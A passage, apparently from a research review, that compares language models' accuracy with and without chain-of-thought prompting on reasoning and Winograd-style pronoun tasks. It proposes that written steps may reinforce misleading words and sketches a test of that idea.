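| GPT-4o | 87.5 → 64.4 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 → 62.7 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 67.7 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 → 62.0 | 66.0 → 54.6 | not tested |
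| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 → 57.1 | not tested | not tested |

The paper's largest drop, 36.3 points on the grammar task, is between GPT-4o and the reasoning-trained o1-preview, so it combines the effect of reasoning with other differences between the two models. GPT-4o's own score fell 23.1 points with written steps.

The other three tasks gave mixed results, and Liu and colleagues suggest that models don't share the limitations that cause the trouble in people. In one task, people become worse at noticing that two statements conflict after they try to explain how both could be true. The people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas models' training data includes a great deal of it. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one version of the task, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a few points.

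In another task, people judge when water in a tilted cup will reach the rim, and they do better by imagining the movement than by describing it. Models have no experience of movement, and chains of thought made no significant difference. The last task asks for the best of four flats after a rapid series of statements about them. This overloads human memory, but a model can reread every statement. Chains of thought mostly helped, except with Llama, which often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

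None of the six tasks involves pronouns. To extend the explanation to Winograd schemas, researchers would need to show that people choose antecedents less accurately after talking the sentence through, and that models fail for the same reason. Resolving a pronoun is usually automatic, but an automatic judgement can still be easy to explain. Anyone can say that a lift fails when the lifter is too weak, but few people can describe a face well enough to pick it out from four similar ones. The psychological research also gives a reason to doubt that the explanation extends to pronouns, because describing a face harmed people's memory of it, but the effect didn't appear for things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement.

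The small average gain on WinoGrande also counts against this explanation, though it may fit some other commonsense questions better. Choosing the best option in CommonsenseQA often takes a sense of what is typical, which may be harder to justify in words than the reason a lift failed. This would explain the losses on CommonsenseQA, but a simpler possibility is that chains lead models to other defensible options.

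### Writing down the misleading word

A chain of thought about the bodybuilder who can't lift the frail senior will probably repeat the word "frail", which might strengthen the link between "weak" and the senior. The model would then be more likely to choose the wrong person than if it had answered without written steps.

This is a hypothesis, and the nearest evidence is indirect. On the vehicle task, GPT-4o with chains stayed at about 8 right out of 10, the score for following the general rule and missing every exception, although the licence plates and correct answers were all in the text. When Liu and colleagues firmly told models to match licence plates, accuracy with chains returned to the level of direct prompting. The chain had apparently drawn attention to the wrong feature, much as a chain about a schema might focus on who is frail. The confirmation bias that Wan and colleagues describe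 could add to the effect if a model that is already more likely to choose the senior then generates reasons for that choice.

The results on concept-reversed schemas don't support a general rule that writing about the characters strengthens misleading associations. If it did, written steps should increase the number of pairs in which both answers are the wrong way round. But adding steps to the solved example roughly halved that number for Llama 3.1 70B and hardly changed it for GPT-3.5. Any harm from repeating the misleading words must have been smaller than the benefit of reasoning for Llama, and such harm doesn't seem to explain GPT-3.5's losses.

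A direct test would give a model two ready-made chains that differ only in how they refer to the people. One would repeat "the frail senior" and "the bodybuilder", while the other would say "the person being lifted" and "the lifter", and both would stop before the conclusion. Researchers could then compare the probability the model assigns to each antecedent. Running the same test on ordinary schemas would provide a check, because there the association points to the right answer. If the hypothesis is correct, repeating the descriptions should lower accuracy on the reversed schemas and raise it on the ordinary ones.
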